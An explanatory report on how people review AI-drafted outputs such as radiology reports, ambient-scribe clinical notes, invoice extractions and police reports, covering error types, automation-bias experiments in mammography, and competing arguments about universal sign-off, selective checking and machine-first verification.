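# Human review of AI outputs drawn from images, recordings and documents

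## How a person checks an AI output against its source

A human reviewer checks an AI output by comparing it with its source, meaning the image, recording or document from which the AI system made it. In hospitals and offices, the comparison usually ends in a sign-off, a formal approval that makes the reviewer accountable for the result.

Senior radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) already check and edit the reports that trainees draft. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) have radiologists review AI drafts in the same way. AI systems now also turn recorded consultations into clinical notes and extract amounts and dates from scanned invoices. Each task follows roughly the same steps: the AI perceives or transcribes the source, interprets it and drafts the output, then a person reviews and approves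 it. Errors can enter at any step, including review and approval.

### A chest X-ray and its draft report

Doctors request a chest X-ray to answer a question, and radiologists read the image with that question in mind. *TransXplainRRG* (2026), which presents a report-writing model, describes one systematic way to read the image, called the "inside-out" method. The radiologist first examines the heart and the structures around it, then the lungs, their borders, the chest wall and the abdomen.

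Huang and colleagues describe how an AI draft enters this routine at a 12-hospital American health system. After an X-ray, a server collects the image, the reason for the examination, the type of procedure and an earlier examination for comparison. The model arranges the images in one square, with current ones on the right and earlier ones on the left. One part of the model converts the square into numerical features, and another writes a report from those features and the clinical details. Within seconds of the X-ray, the draft appears as a template in the radiologists' existing dictation software. The radiologist looks at the image, verifies and edits the text, and finalises it. Other clinicians then use the final report to decide on treatment.

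Commercial tools of this kind have yet to reach the American market. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company statement, describes an investigational drafting product that the US Food and Drug Administration has not cleared. Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that another company was working on preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings.

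*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides the reading of an image into four tasks. The reader detects that something may be there, recognises it as abnormal, works out what type of lesion it is, and reaches a diagnosis. The paper is about human readers, but an AI draft can go wrong at the same steps. The model may miss a small nodule, describe it as a blood vessel, or name the wrong disease.

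Drafting adds another risk, because a model can produce fluent text that is barely based on the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found that image-and-text models often answer from the wording of the question and from memorised knowledge. They point out that such an answer looks the same as a correct one until the right answer depends on the image. A sentence like "the lungs are clear" fits most chest X-rays, so a reviewer can't tell from the wording whether the model based it on the X-ray being reviewed.

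The reviewer can also make mistakes. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* separates perceptual errors, where the radiologist does not see an abnormality that is visible in retrospect, from cognitive errors, where the radiologist sees it but misjudges what it means. Waite and colleagues further divide missed findings by where the reader looked and for how long: the reader never looked at the lesion, looked too briefly to recognise it, or looked long enough but dismissed it. A reviewer with an AI draft on the screen can still make any of these errors.

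### A recorded consultation and its note

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, follows the process stage by stage, and each stage uses only the output of the previous one.

The recording device measures the microphone's signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Anything nobody said aloud is already missing from the recording, such as the sore spot a patient pointed to or a swelling the doctor felt but didn't mention.

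Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. Fast speech, background noise and technical words make errors more likely. *Halving transcription time* (Sponholz, Weilinghoff and Schopf, 2025) gives a German example from research interviews about disability, in which the software transcribed "Barrieren" (barriers) as "Bayern" (Bavaria). In the same interviews, it sometimes transcribed the noise of a wheelchair joystick as "uh" or "hm".

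The software also has to assign each stretch of speech to a speaker. Assigning it to the wrong one changes the meaning even when the words are right. In Kuhn's example, the software records a clinician's question, "Any chest pain?", as the patient's statement that they have chest pain. The same kind of error can attribute a relative's illness to the patient.

Finally, a language model condenses the transcript into a note. It may record something the patient denied, overstate how certain something was, or keep a dose that the doctor later corrected. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives another example, in which the product records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. Some products also attach clinical codes or draft a referral letter, so a single mistake can reach several documents.

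The clinician who held the consultation reviews the draft. In Kuhn's account, the clinician compares it with the encounter, confirms that the important information is there and belongs to the right person, removes anything unsupported, and signs. In practice, the clinician will often be comparing the draft with their memory of the encounter. Unlike the recording, that memory can include where the patient pointed, but it fades. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England therefore asks for a check every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. The guidance also allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Once they are deleted, nobody can check the note against them.

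### A scanned invoice and its extracted fields

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes a fictitious invoice in which a components firm bills a retailer 51,000.00 rupees for sensor modules and 9,750.00 for calibration and freight. The taxable subtotal is 60,750.00, the tax is 10,772.50 and the total due is 71,522.50. An accounts department wants these figures, along with the invoice number, the date and the supplier's name, as separate entries in its payment system.

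The system first locates and transcribes the visible characters. It then converts them into a standard form, which depends on the number convention used. In the continental style, "1.250,00 EUR" means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. Finally, the system decides what an amount represents, such as the tax, the total or a debit, a step Lonkar calls business interpretation. Lonkar wants systems to store the result of each step separately, because a reviewer who sees only the finished value cannot tell which step failed.

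Errors at the first step include a misread digit, a dropped minus sign, and a decimal shift that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. An error of interpretation can occur even when the software reads every digit correctly. For example, if it copies 60,750.00 accurately from the page but wrongly records it as the total due, the supplier receives too little.

Arithmetic can catch some misreadings. Suppose the system reads one of an invoice's two line amounts as 57,000.00 instead of 51,000.00. The lines then add up to 66,750.00, which doesn't match the subtotal, so the software can flag the invoice. But the invoice number isn't part of any sum, so these checks can't catch a wrong digit there. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the system misread anything, since the supplier may have added incorrectly. The reviewer has to look at the page, and can then confirm the value, correct it, decline to give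 one, or escalate the case.

### Finding the place in the source

These three reviewers face quite different work even when the outputs are equally short.

A reviewer can see the whole of a single X-ray at once. Waite and colleagues report that expert radiologists can identify subtle abnormalities in an image shown for only a quarter of a second; on one account, this first impression then guides a slower, detailed search. But the reviewer can't find a nodule by typing "nodule", as they could in a searchable document. A reviewer checking a reported nodule in the right upper lung knows roughly where to look, but one checking a statement that there is no nodule has to search the whole image. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) acknowledge in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, a design for reporting software, that normal and negative statements may not correspond to any particular part of the image.

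Scans with many slices are also harder to take in than a flat X-ray. Waite and colleagues cite two studies of nodule searches on chest CT. Readers covered 69% of the lung tissue with their central vision on average in one study and about 27% in the other. The studies defined central vision differently, which may explain much of the gap, but in both, readers never looked directly at a good part of the lung.

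A reviewer can't take in a recording at a glance. Hearing all of it takes at least as long as the conversation did, unless the playback is faster. Correcting a transcript takes longer still. In the interviews that Sponholz and colleagues studied, a doctoral student spent about 2 hours and 19 minutes on each hour of audio, though this was to produce a full verbatim transcript, which is more exacting than checking a clinical note. Timestamps shorten the search by letting the reviewer jump from a line of the transcript to the matching moment in the audio. But the transcript is itself an AI output and can contain errors, so a search for "Barrieren" will not find the passage where the software wrote "Bayern" instead.

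Documents are the easiest to navigate because a reviewer can search them by word and cite them by page, though word search in a scan depends on the machine's own reading of the text. They are harder to check when they are long, and financial documents often put the information needed to interpret a number somewhere other than beside it. Another of Lonkar's examples is a monthly summary with revenue of 18,420 and a note at the top that amounts are in thousands of rupees. A reviewer who compares the extracted "18,420" with the table cell will find an exact match and may approve a figure that is a thousand times too small.

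Some systems attach an evidence link, a pointer from a statement to the region, page or moment that supports it, so the reviewer does not have to search the source.

### Kinds of error and outcomes of review

An error of commission is a statement in the output that the source does not support, such as the invented chest pain. An error of omission is something that matters in the source but is missing from the output, such as a drug allergy that the patient mentioned and the note lacks. Some mistakes are both, as when a draft reports clear lungs and the image shows a tumour.

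To find errors of commission, the reviewer can take each statement in the output and look for its support in the source. Omissions leave no statement to check, so the reviewer has to go through the source independently and ask what ought to be in the output, which is close to doing the original job again. Kuhn makes the related point that a gap may not be obvious from the draft. Invoices are a partial exception because the accounts department knows beforehand which fields it needs and can easily see an empty one. A reviewer checking a clinical note has no complete list of what the patient might have said.

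Lonkar distinguishes four outcomes of review:

- The reviewer detects an error and corrects it.
- The reviewer accepts an error.
- The reviewer changes an output that was correct.
- The reviewer cannot resolve an ambiguity and escalates the case.

A correct output can also pass review unchanged, and with a good system this will be the most common case.

A reviewer may accept an error because they never opened the source, because they looked at it and missed the problem, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own look at the source would have contradicted it. A reviewer may also change a correct value to a wrong one, which gets less attention. For example, a bookkeeper used to English notation sees "1.250,00" on the page and "1,250.00" in the system, and changes the entry to 1.25. When the source doesn't provide enough evidence to decide, such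 as when a coffee stain covers a digit, the reviewer should escalate. Escalating takes a second person's time but avoids a made-up value.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers check every output and escalate none. They correct 60% of the wrong ones and introduce errors into 2% of the 950 correct ones.

| | Before review | Correct after review | Wrong after review |
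|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 950 | 931 | 19 |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 961 | 39 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong after review, here 20 + 19 = 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%, compared with 5% without review. Although the reviewers caught most of the errors, they reduced the number of wrong outputs by only 11, or 22%.

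In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with, *d* the detection rate and *s* the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, then

escape rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

Review lowers the number of wrong outputs only when *p* is greater than *s*/(*d* + *s*), which is about 3.2% with the figures above. Suppose the system improves until only 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, while the reviewers stay as they are. They catch 12 and leave 8, but they also spoil about 20 of the 980 correct ones, so about 28 outputs are wrong after review instead of 20. Only measurement can show whether real reviewers spoil close to 2% of correct outputs. The formula also counts all errors equally, even though catching a tumour matters far more than misplacing a few commas.

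The result also depends on whether one counts errors or notes. If a note contains two errors and the clinician fixes one, the clinician has caught half the errors, but the note is still wrong.

An organisation that logs edits will see only 49 changed outputs and 951 unchanged ones, not the full breakdown in the table above. The log does not show that 30 of the changes were good and 19 were bad, or that 20 of the unchanged outputs contain errors the reviewer accepted. To find this out, somebody has to compare the outputs with their sources a second time. Researchers sometimes plant seeded errors instead, so that they know the number and location of those errors in advance.

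### Review before use and scoring

Comparing an output with its source to score it differs from reviewing it before use, although both are called "review" and the same people may do both. A reviewer checking an output before use decides what goes into the record, the payment or the treatment, while a verdict given in scoring goes into a measurement or into data for training a model.

Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of review at one institution. In the first, radiologists edited AI drafts and finalised the reports as part of patient care. In the second, other radiologists rated a sample of finished reports on a four-point scale, from disagreeing with most of the report to agreeing that it covered all findings appropriately. These raters did not know whether a report had started as an AI draft and never rated their own work, so they were more detached from the report than a radiologist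 about to sign it.

The instructions also differ. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists scored each report as having clinically significant errors, only insignificant ones, or none that needed fixing, and the researchers told them to disregard style. The study counted a missing sentence as an omission, and anything that could be fixed by changing an existing sentence as a "sentence error". Clinicians who sign their own notes do care about style. Kuhn describes them trimming and rearranging drafts that contain no mistakes, so the amount of editing before use is a poor measure of how many errors a draft contained.

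In Singla and colleagues' study, annotators compared machine-written answers with the images and corrected the wrong ones. The corrected set became the answer key for scoring eleven models. An annotator's mistake causes right answers to be marked wrong, or wrong answers to be marked right, every time someone runs the test.

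## Four views of what human review can do

Writers on AI drafting disagree about how many errors human review removes in practice, and so about who should do the checking. They take four positions, and some writers hold more than one.

### An accountable person should check every output

Axon sells body cameras and software to police forces. Its product Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and drafts a police report from the transcript. The company calls its approach "officer-in-the-loop". An officer cannot submit the report without reviewing the draft, filling in missing information by hand and signing off on its accuracy. Axon concedes that AI makes mistakes and offers the compulsory review as one of its safeguards. As a precedent, it notes that many officers already complete reports by calling a phone line, then sign off on the result.

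Doctors who use ambient scribes make a similar argument. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch drafts in which the software turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reports no fun. Another draft advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only described their history of cancer treatment. The article concludes that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". Such drafts clearly need review, and Kuhn cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error.

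*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents mostly agree that a generated note is provisional until a clinician has reviewed it. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, promises patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes". Ontario's privacy guidance requires a check for accuracy before the text enters the medical record, and Manitoba's calls for a label naming the software that generated the note.

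The best argument for this view is that the reviewer often has information the machine lacks. The officer and the doctor were in the room, so they can recognise a sentence that makes no sense for this suspect or this patient. They also have the authority to reject it, and a named person is then accountable for the record.

The European Union's AI Act puts a version of the idea into law. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include certain regulated products and their safety components, as well as systems used in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An invoice reader does not obviously fit either description. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret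 its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, and its preamble cites late technical standards among the reasons for amending the Act. Systems on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

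The article requires oversight "commensurate with the risks", which leaves room for checking only some outputs. It comes closest to requiring a check of every output for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even there, it allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find the provision on automation bias weak for different reasons. It requires the provider to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises where the reviewers work, at the organisation that uses the system. Reviewers who know about the bias can still give in to it. A regulator would also struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

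All of this assumes that a reviewer who looks will find the errors. The cardiology examples support that assumption less than they seem to, because they are errors that somebody noticed. "The patient reports no fun" is obviously wrong, but "nebivolol 5 mg" in place of 2.5 mg would look normal. Axon's own evidence doesn't settle the question either. It cites a study in which 24 experts rated Draft One reports equal to officer-only reports in comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity, and better in terminology and coherence, but none of these five qualities is accuracy against the recording.

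A less obvious assumption is that reviewers' time grows with the amount of text. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reviewer who checks some of the claims in a document and passes it if those are correct. Suppose half of all documents are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. If the reviewer wants at least 80% of the passed documents to be clean, a document with 10 claims needs 5 checks and one with 80 claims needs 40. A 90% target raises these numbers to 7 and 53. A clinician with two minutes per note can therefore be less sure of a long note than of a short one, even when both contain the same number of errors. The model overstates the reviewer's accuracy because it assumes that no individual check ever goes wrong.

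### Sign-off is a weak safeguard that moves the blame

Green (2021) argues that human oversight policies for government algorithms let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm their systems do. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

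*Regulating the drafting fiction* similarly criticizes the label "draft" on clinical notes as a "risk-shifting hinge", because the word reassures the patient while making the output the clinician's professional liability. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that American policymakers are making human review their default safeguard for AI in government, and thinks the assumption behind this approach needs much closer scrutiny.

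Williams (2026) gives the most developed version, in a legal setting. *From Process to Evidence* examines the rules and guidelines on AI in the New York court system. Under these, lawyers are expected to understand their tools, verify the output and certify that they have done so. But to decide how much to verify, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a given task and how easily a reader can spot the failure, and nobody has measured either for most legal drafting. A signature shows that a review took place, but not whether that review could have caught the errors. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

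Williams then argues that even a diligent review of the output cannot catch errors of omission. Suppose an AI tool drafts a legal brief and leaves out a decision that binds the court. The lawyer can discover the gap only by researching the question herself, which is the work she gave to the tool. Unless she gives up that saving and does the research, the omission stays in the brief. Reviewing the output therefore cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle", in Williams's words.

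This argument seems right for a reviewer who has only the output to go on. Applying it to notes, images and forms requires two further premises. One is that the reviewer has no independent knowledge of what belongs in the text. A doctor who held the consultation does have some, and in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe restoring details that the software had dropped. Their accounts can't show how many other omissions they missed, because they can't report details they have forgotten.

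The other premise is that finding a gap takes as much work as doing the job. That is nearly true of an X-ray, where most of the work is looking, and plainly false of an invoice with an empty field. A clinical note falls in between, because it takes effort to write as well as to think through, and a doctor may remember in a second an allergy that would have taken a minute to type up with everything around it. The argument is strongest for images and long case files, and weakens as the expected contents become more predictable.

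### The case against AI-drafted police reports

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants police to stop using AI to draft reports. Stanley (2024) gives its reasons in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. Language models make things up, and speech recognition is less accurate for Black English than for other speech, so transcript errors can compound in the draft. In minor cases, the report is often the only account, apart from the defendant's, that prosecutors and judges see. Stanley doubts that officers will read the drafts carefully enough to catch the mistakes.

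The way police forces use Draft One gives some support to his doubts. The software can insert absurd sentences into a draft, such as one about a flying squirrel, so that a department can tell whether officers are reading it. Axon's chief executive said that most agencies would not use this feature. The software excludes arrests and felonies by default, but company executives said that most agencies using it at the time ran it on all incidents. The digital-rights group EFF says that the software does not save the AI draft, so nobody can later see what an officer changed.

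Stanley's most interesting objection would apply even if every draft were accurate. A body-camera recording and an officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. The officer may have smelled something or noticed that a person was frightened, which a microphone doesn't record. But a person who reads or watches an account of an event may later remember the account instead. If the officer starts from a draft made from the recording, the court gets the recording and a paraphrase of it, and may lose the officer's own recollection. The draft may also help a dishonest officer justify a search after the fact, by including a background remark that the officer never heard.

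Stanley takes a last reason from the law professor Andrew Ferguson. Having to write down why they stopped or searched someone reminds officers of the legal limits on their power, but approving a paragraph that a machine wrote may not do that.

The case for universal review relied on the reviewer having been at the incident, and these objections use that fact against it. If reading the draft changes what the reviewer remembers, the memory is no longer an independent check on the draft. How much a draft does this is an empirical question. Stanley argues mainly from what psychologists know about memory and from the dispute over letting officers watch footage before giving a statement. He suggests a modest remedy, in which officers record a spoken account of the incident, software transcribes and tidies it, and the department keeps the audio. This would still save typing, but officers would give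 their account before the software wrote anything.

### Who gets blamed when the radiologist disagrees

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment relevant to the claim about blame. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old patient who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient a blood thinner, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

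The participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Among participants who read about a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those who read about two. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the lower figure was close to the one for scenarios in which the radiologist used no AI.

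The missed bleed and the injury were the same in both versions, and only the procedure differed. So a hospital could reduce its radiologists' legal exposure by changing the order of work, whether or not this helped any patient. An earlier experiment by the same team, using the same case, found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this incentive leads radiologists to learn not to disagree with AI, which results in extra scans and anxiety for patients.

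Still, the study supports only part of the view that sign-off moves blame. Participants could judge only the radiologist, not the software company or the hospital. The AI was also right in this story, so the study did not test whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed as well. And people answering an online questionnaire may judge differently from a jury that has heard both sides.

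Radiologists have a better reason than liability to read a scan first without AI. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, says that AI errors can mislead radiologists who would have been right on their own. Reading the scan independently first might prevent this, though it takes more time. As with Stanley's dictated police report, the person commits to an observation before seeing the AI's output.

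### People should check where checking pays

Reviewers' time is limited, so some writers conclude that an organisation should spend it where it prevents the most harm. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that takes minutes and sometimes finds a defect. If errors are rare enough and easy enough to fix later, the search isn't worth the time, so a sensible worker stops checking when the error rate is below the break-even point.

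Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, applies similar reasoning to document work in financial firms. He ran six kinds of task, from extracting the terms of a fund to comparing several filings, on four families of models. When a tool gave answers with no indication of confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping any and had to check them all. When the same tools had to cite their sources and state their confidence, a reviewer could start with the least confident answers and check about 49% of the output on average. Errors among the unchecked answers stayed within the limit of 1% of all items in 17 of 20 configurations and exceeded it in the other three.

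Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a stronger conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI showed them a confident prediction. The best policy was to let the AI decide cases where its confidence was high and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Giving people AI help added negligible benefit beyond this selective automation. On this evidence, human review of confident outputs adds little, because people check them least carefully.

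Whether this carries over depends first on whether confidence tracks accuracy, and for some of Ahuja's tasks it didn't. When the tools summarised real fund filings, their stated confidence scored 0.52 at separating right statements from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A reviewer who started with the statements with the lowest confidence would have done about as well by picking at random.

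Better confidence scores also wouldn't reveal omissions like those in Williams. A system can attach a score to a statement it makes, but when it leaves a drug allergy out of a note, there is no statement to score. This problem arises in drafting reports but not in fact-checking, where each item is a claim to judge.

The organisation must also know the tool's error rate before it can stop checking, and it can learn that rate only by checking. Lijo uses 0.85% as an example of a break-even error rate. He calculates that to show with 95% confidence that a tool's rate is lower, someone must audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. This assumes that the auditors miss nothing. If they catch only 60% of wrong drafts, the same result shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%.

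Finally, whether review is worthwhile depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Lijo includes the downstream harm from an error in the calculation and notes that it often falls on someone else. A clinic that checks fewer notes might save ten minutes a day, while a patient is left with the wrong diagnosis in their record. Bernstein describes a similar choice in breast screening, where software can clear some images without a radiologist. A more cautious threshold means fewer wrongly cleared images but more reading. He leaves each practice to set its own threshold, and the patients whose images are cleared have no part in that decision.

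### Machines should check first, and people should settle disputes and audit

Other writers would still have everything checked, but mostly by software. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes this for research results that AI systems produce in bulk. Software compares each claim with the evidence, and a person steps in at just four points, to make decisions that only the head of the research can make. For example, after the audit the person decides whether to retry a step that departed from the plan, accept it with a label, change the target or stop.

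*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports a similar audit of a well-known collection of datasets. One AI agent read the original publications and filled in a record for each dataset, quoting the sentence that supported each important entry. A second agent read the sources before the draft, then marked each claim as confirmed, contradicted, not found or misquoted. It could also flag omissions, which a checker that read only the draft could not do. The human authors decided the cases where the agents disagreed or had low confidence.

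For images, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a cautious use of AI on photographs of the back of the eye. Some research centres have two specialists read each photograph. The study replaced one of them with AI, so a person still read each image, and an arbitration step settled disagreements. This considerably reduced the amount of human reading while keeping diagnostic performance comparable in selected settings.

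The proposal is attractive because a machine can go back through a two-hour recording for every note without its attention lapsing, and can search the source for omissions on its own. But it works only if the machines disagree, or at least signal uncertainty, when something is wrong. If they make the same mistake, the case never reaches a person. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* acknowledges that a claim every tool misreads in the same way will appear to be free of problems.

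*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) provides a model for working out the consequences. Nine AI systems vote on each case. Normally each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. But in 10% of cases something misleads them all, such as a smudged digit that looks like a different one, and then each is wrong 90% of the time. With these numbers, a 5–4 vote is wrong in about 21% of cases and a unanimous vote in about 24%, so a person who ruled only on the close votes would miss all the errors in the unanimous ones.

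The figures are assumptions, and real systems may fail together less often. But Ahuja found a small real example of this. One of his answer keys was wrong, so he was marking two models down for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and he found the error only because a result looked implausible. This is a reason to take the auditing half of the proposal seriously, and to have people check a random sample of agreed cases against the source as well as settle the disputed ones.

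### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement rests on premises that researchers can test. The case for a universal check depends on reviewers finding errors when they look, both in images and in notes made from recordings. If they find nearly all of the errors, the complaint that sign-off is hollow is much weaker, although Stanley's point about memory still holds. Whether access to the source helps is a separate question, since a reviewer may have the recording and never play it. If reviewers can find omissions with reasonable effort by replaying the recording or following an evidence link, Williams's argument applies only to people who read the output alone.

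Those who would check every output and those who would check selectively disagree about the cost of review. If review costs less than AI drafting saves, an organisation can afford to check every output and need not guess which ones are safe. If it costs more, the organisation must lose money, check badly or check fewer outputs.

Agreement among reviewers matters to all four positions. If one radiologist corrects a sentence that another would have left alone, it is unclear whether the correction fixed an error. Similarly, an arbiter's ruling on conflicting machine outputs is less useful if another arbiter would have ruled the other way. Whether selection or machine checking can replace some human review depends on the errors that systems make confidently or in common, and on how many of those errors a sample audit would find.

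## Do reviewers find errors in AI readings of images?

Radiology offers the best measurements of how well reviewers find AI errors. The reviewer has the image on the screen, and a biopsy or several years of follow-up often shows whether the reading was correct. Most of the experiments use mammograms, which are breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. A reader either clears each mammogram or recalls the woman for further tests.

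Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women they clear. An AI tool can mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked (a false negative) or by marking something harmless (a false positive). A reader's sensitivity for cancers the AI left unmarked is also the share of the AI's false negatives that the reader catches.

### Following wrong advice

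The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias can lead people to act on a system's bad advice or overlook problems it fails to flag.

Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice in 2023. As RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

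| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group made errors more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Because the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy.

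The effect may not be specific to machines either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a similar test that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan ran with a real AI system. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, with at least a month between sessions. They worked first without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's output. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong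 but still plausible.

In each AI-assisted session, six radiologists each read 60 altered examinations, giving 360 readings with wrong advice. In half of these, the radiologist saw the AI's recommendation before deciding and followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). In the other half, the radiologist decided first and then saw the recommendation, and abandoned a correct first impression for the AI's wrong category in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

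Heatmaps roughly halved both figures, to 32 and 31 of 180. The least experienced radiologists improved most. When the AI's reading came first, they followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

Heatmaps may help less in a clinic than they did in the experiment. The heatmap session always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the same images twice. The researchers also altered the recommended category, and if the heatmap still came from the unaltered model, it could contradict the recommendation and hint at the error. A real AI error might not produce that contradiction, because the same mistake would affect both. The system in Dratsch's experiment also displayed a heatmap, and its users still followed bad advice. Pesapane himself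 warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

The Milan researchers present their results as evidence that the bias exists and that a display can change it, not as an estimate of how often it occurs. Half of their examinations showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

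Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the system is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, covers a tool of this kind, which tells readers how reliable the AI's interpretation is. It was presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. These figures combine cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong, so they don't show whether readers caught more of its errors.

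### When the AI misses a cancer

When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has to find it without a prompt, whereas a wrong category at least gives the reader something to disagree with. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied what happens after such misses in *Automation bias in action*, and published their full results in *Radiology* in July 2026.

Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme took part. Their median experience was 14 years. They read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was often wrong:

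| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 marked | 14 missed |
| No cancer | 6 left unmarked | 14 falsely marked |

Readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, misstates this fall of 32 percentage points as a 32 percent difference. Readers found about 45% fewer of these cancers with AI.

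Readers raised fewer false alarms with AI even when it wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, whereas automation bias would predict more. Among the 14 women whose mammograms were wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI.

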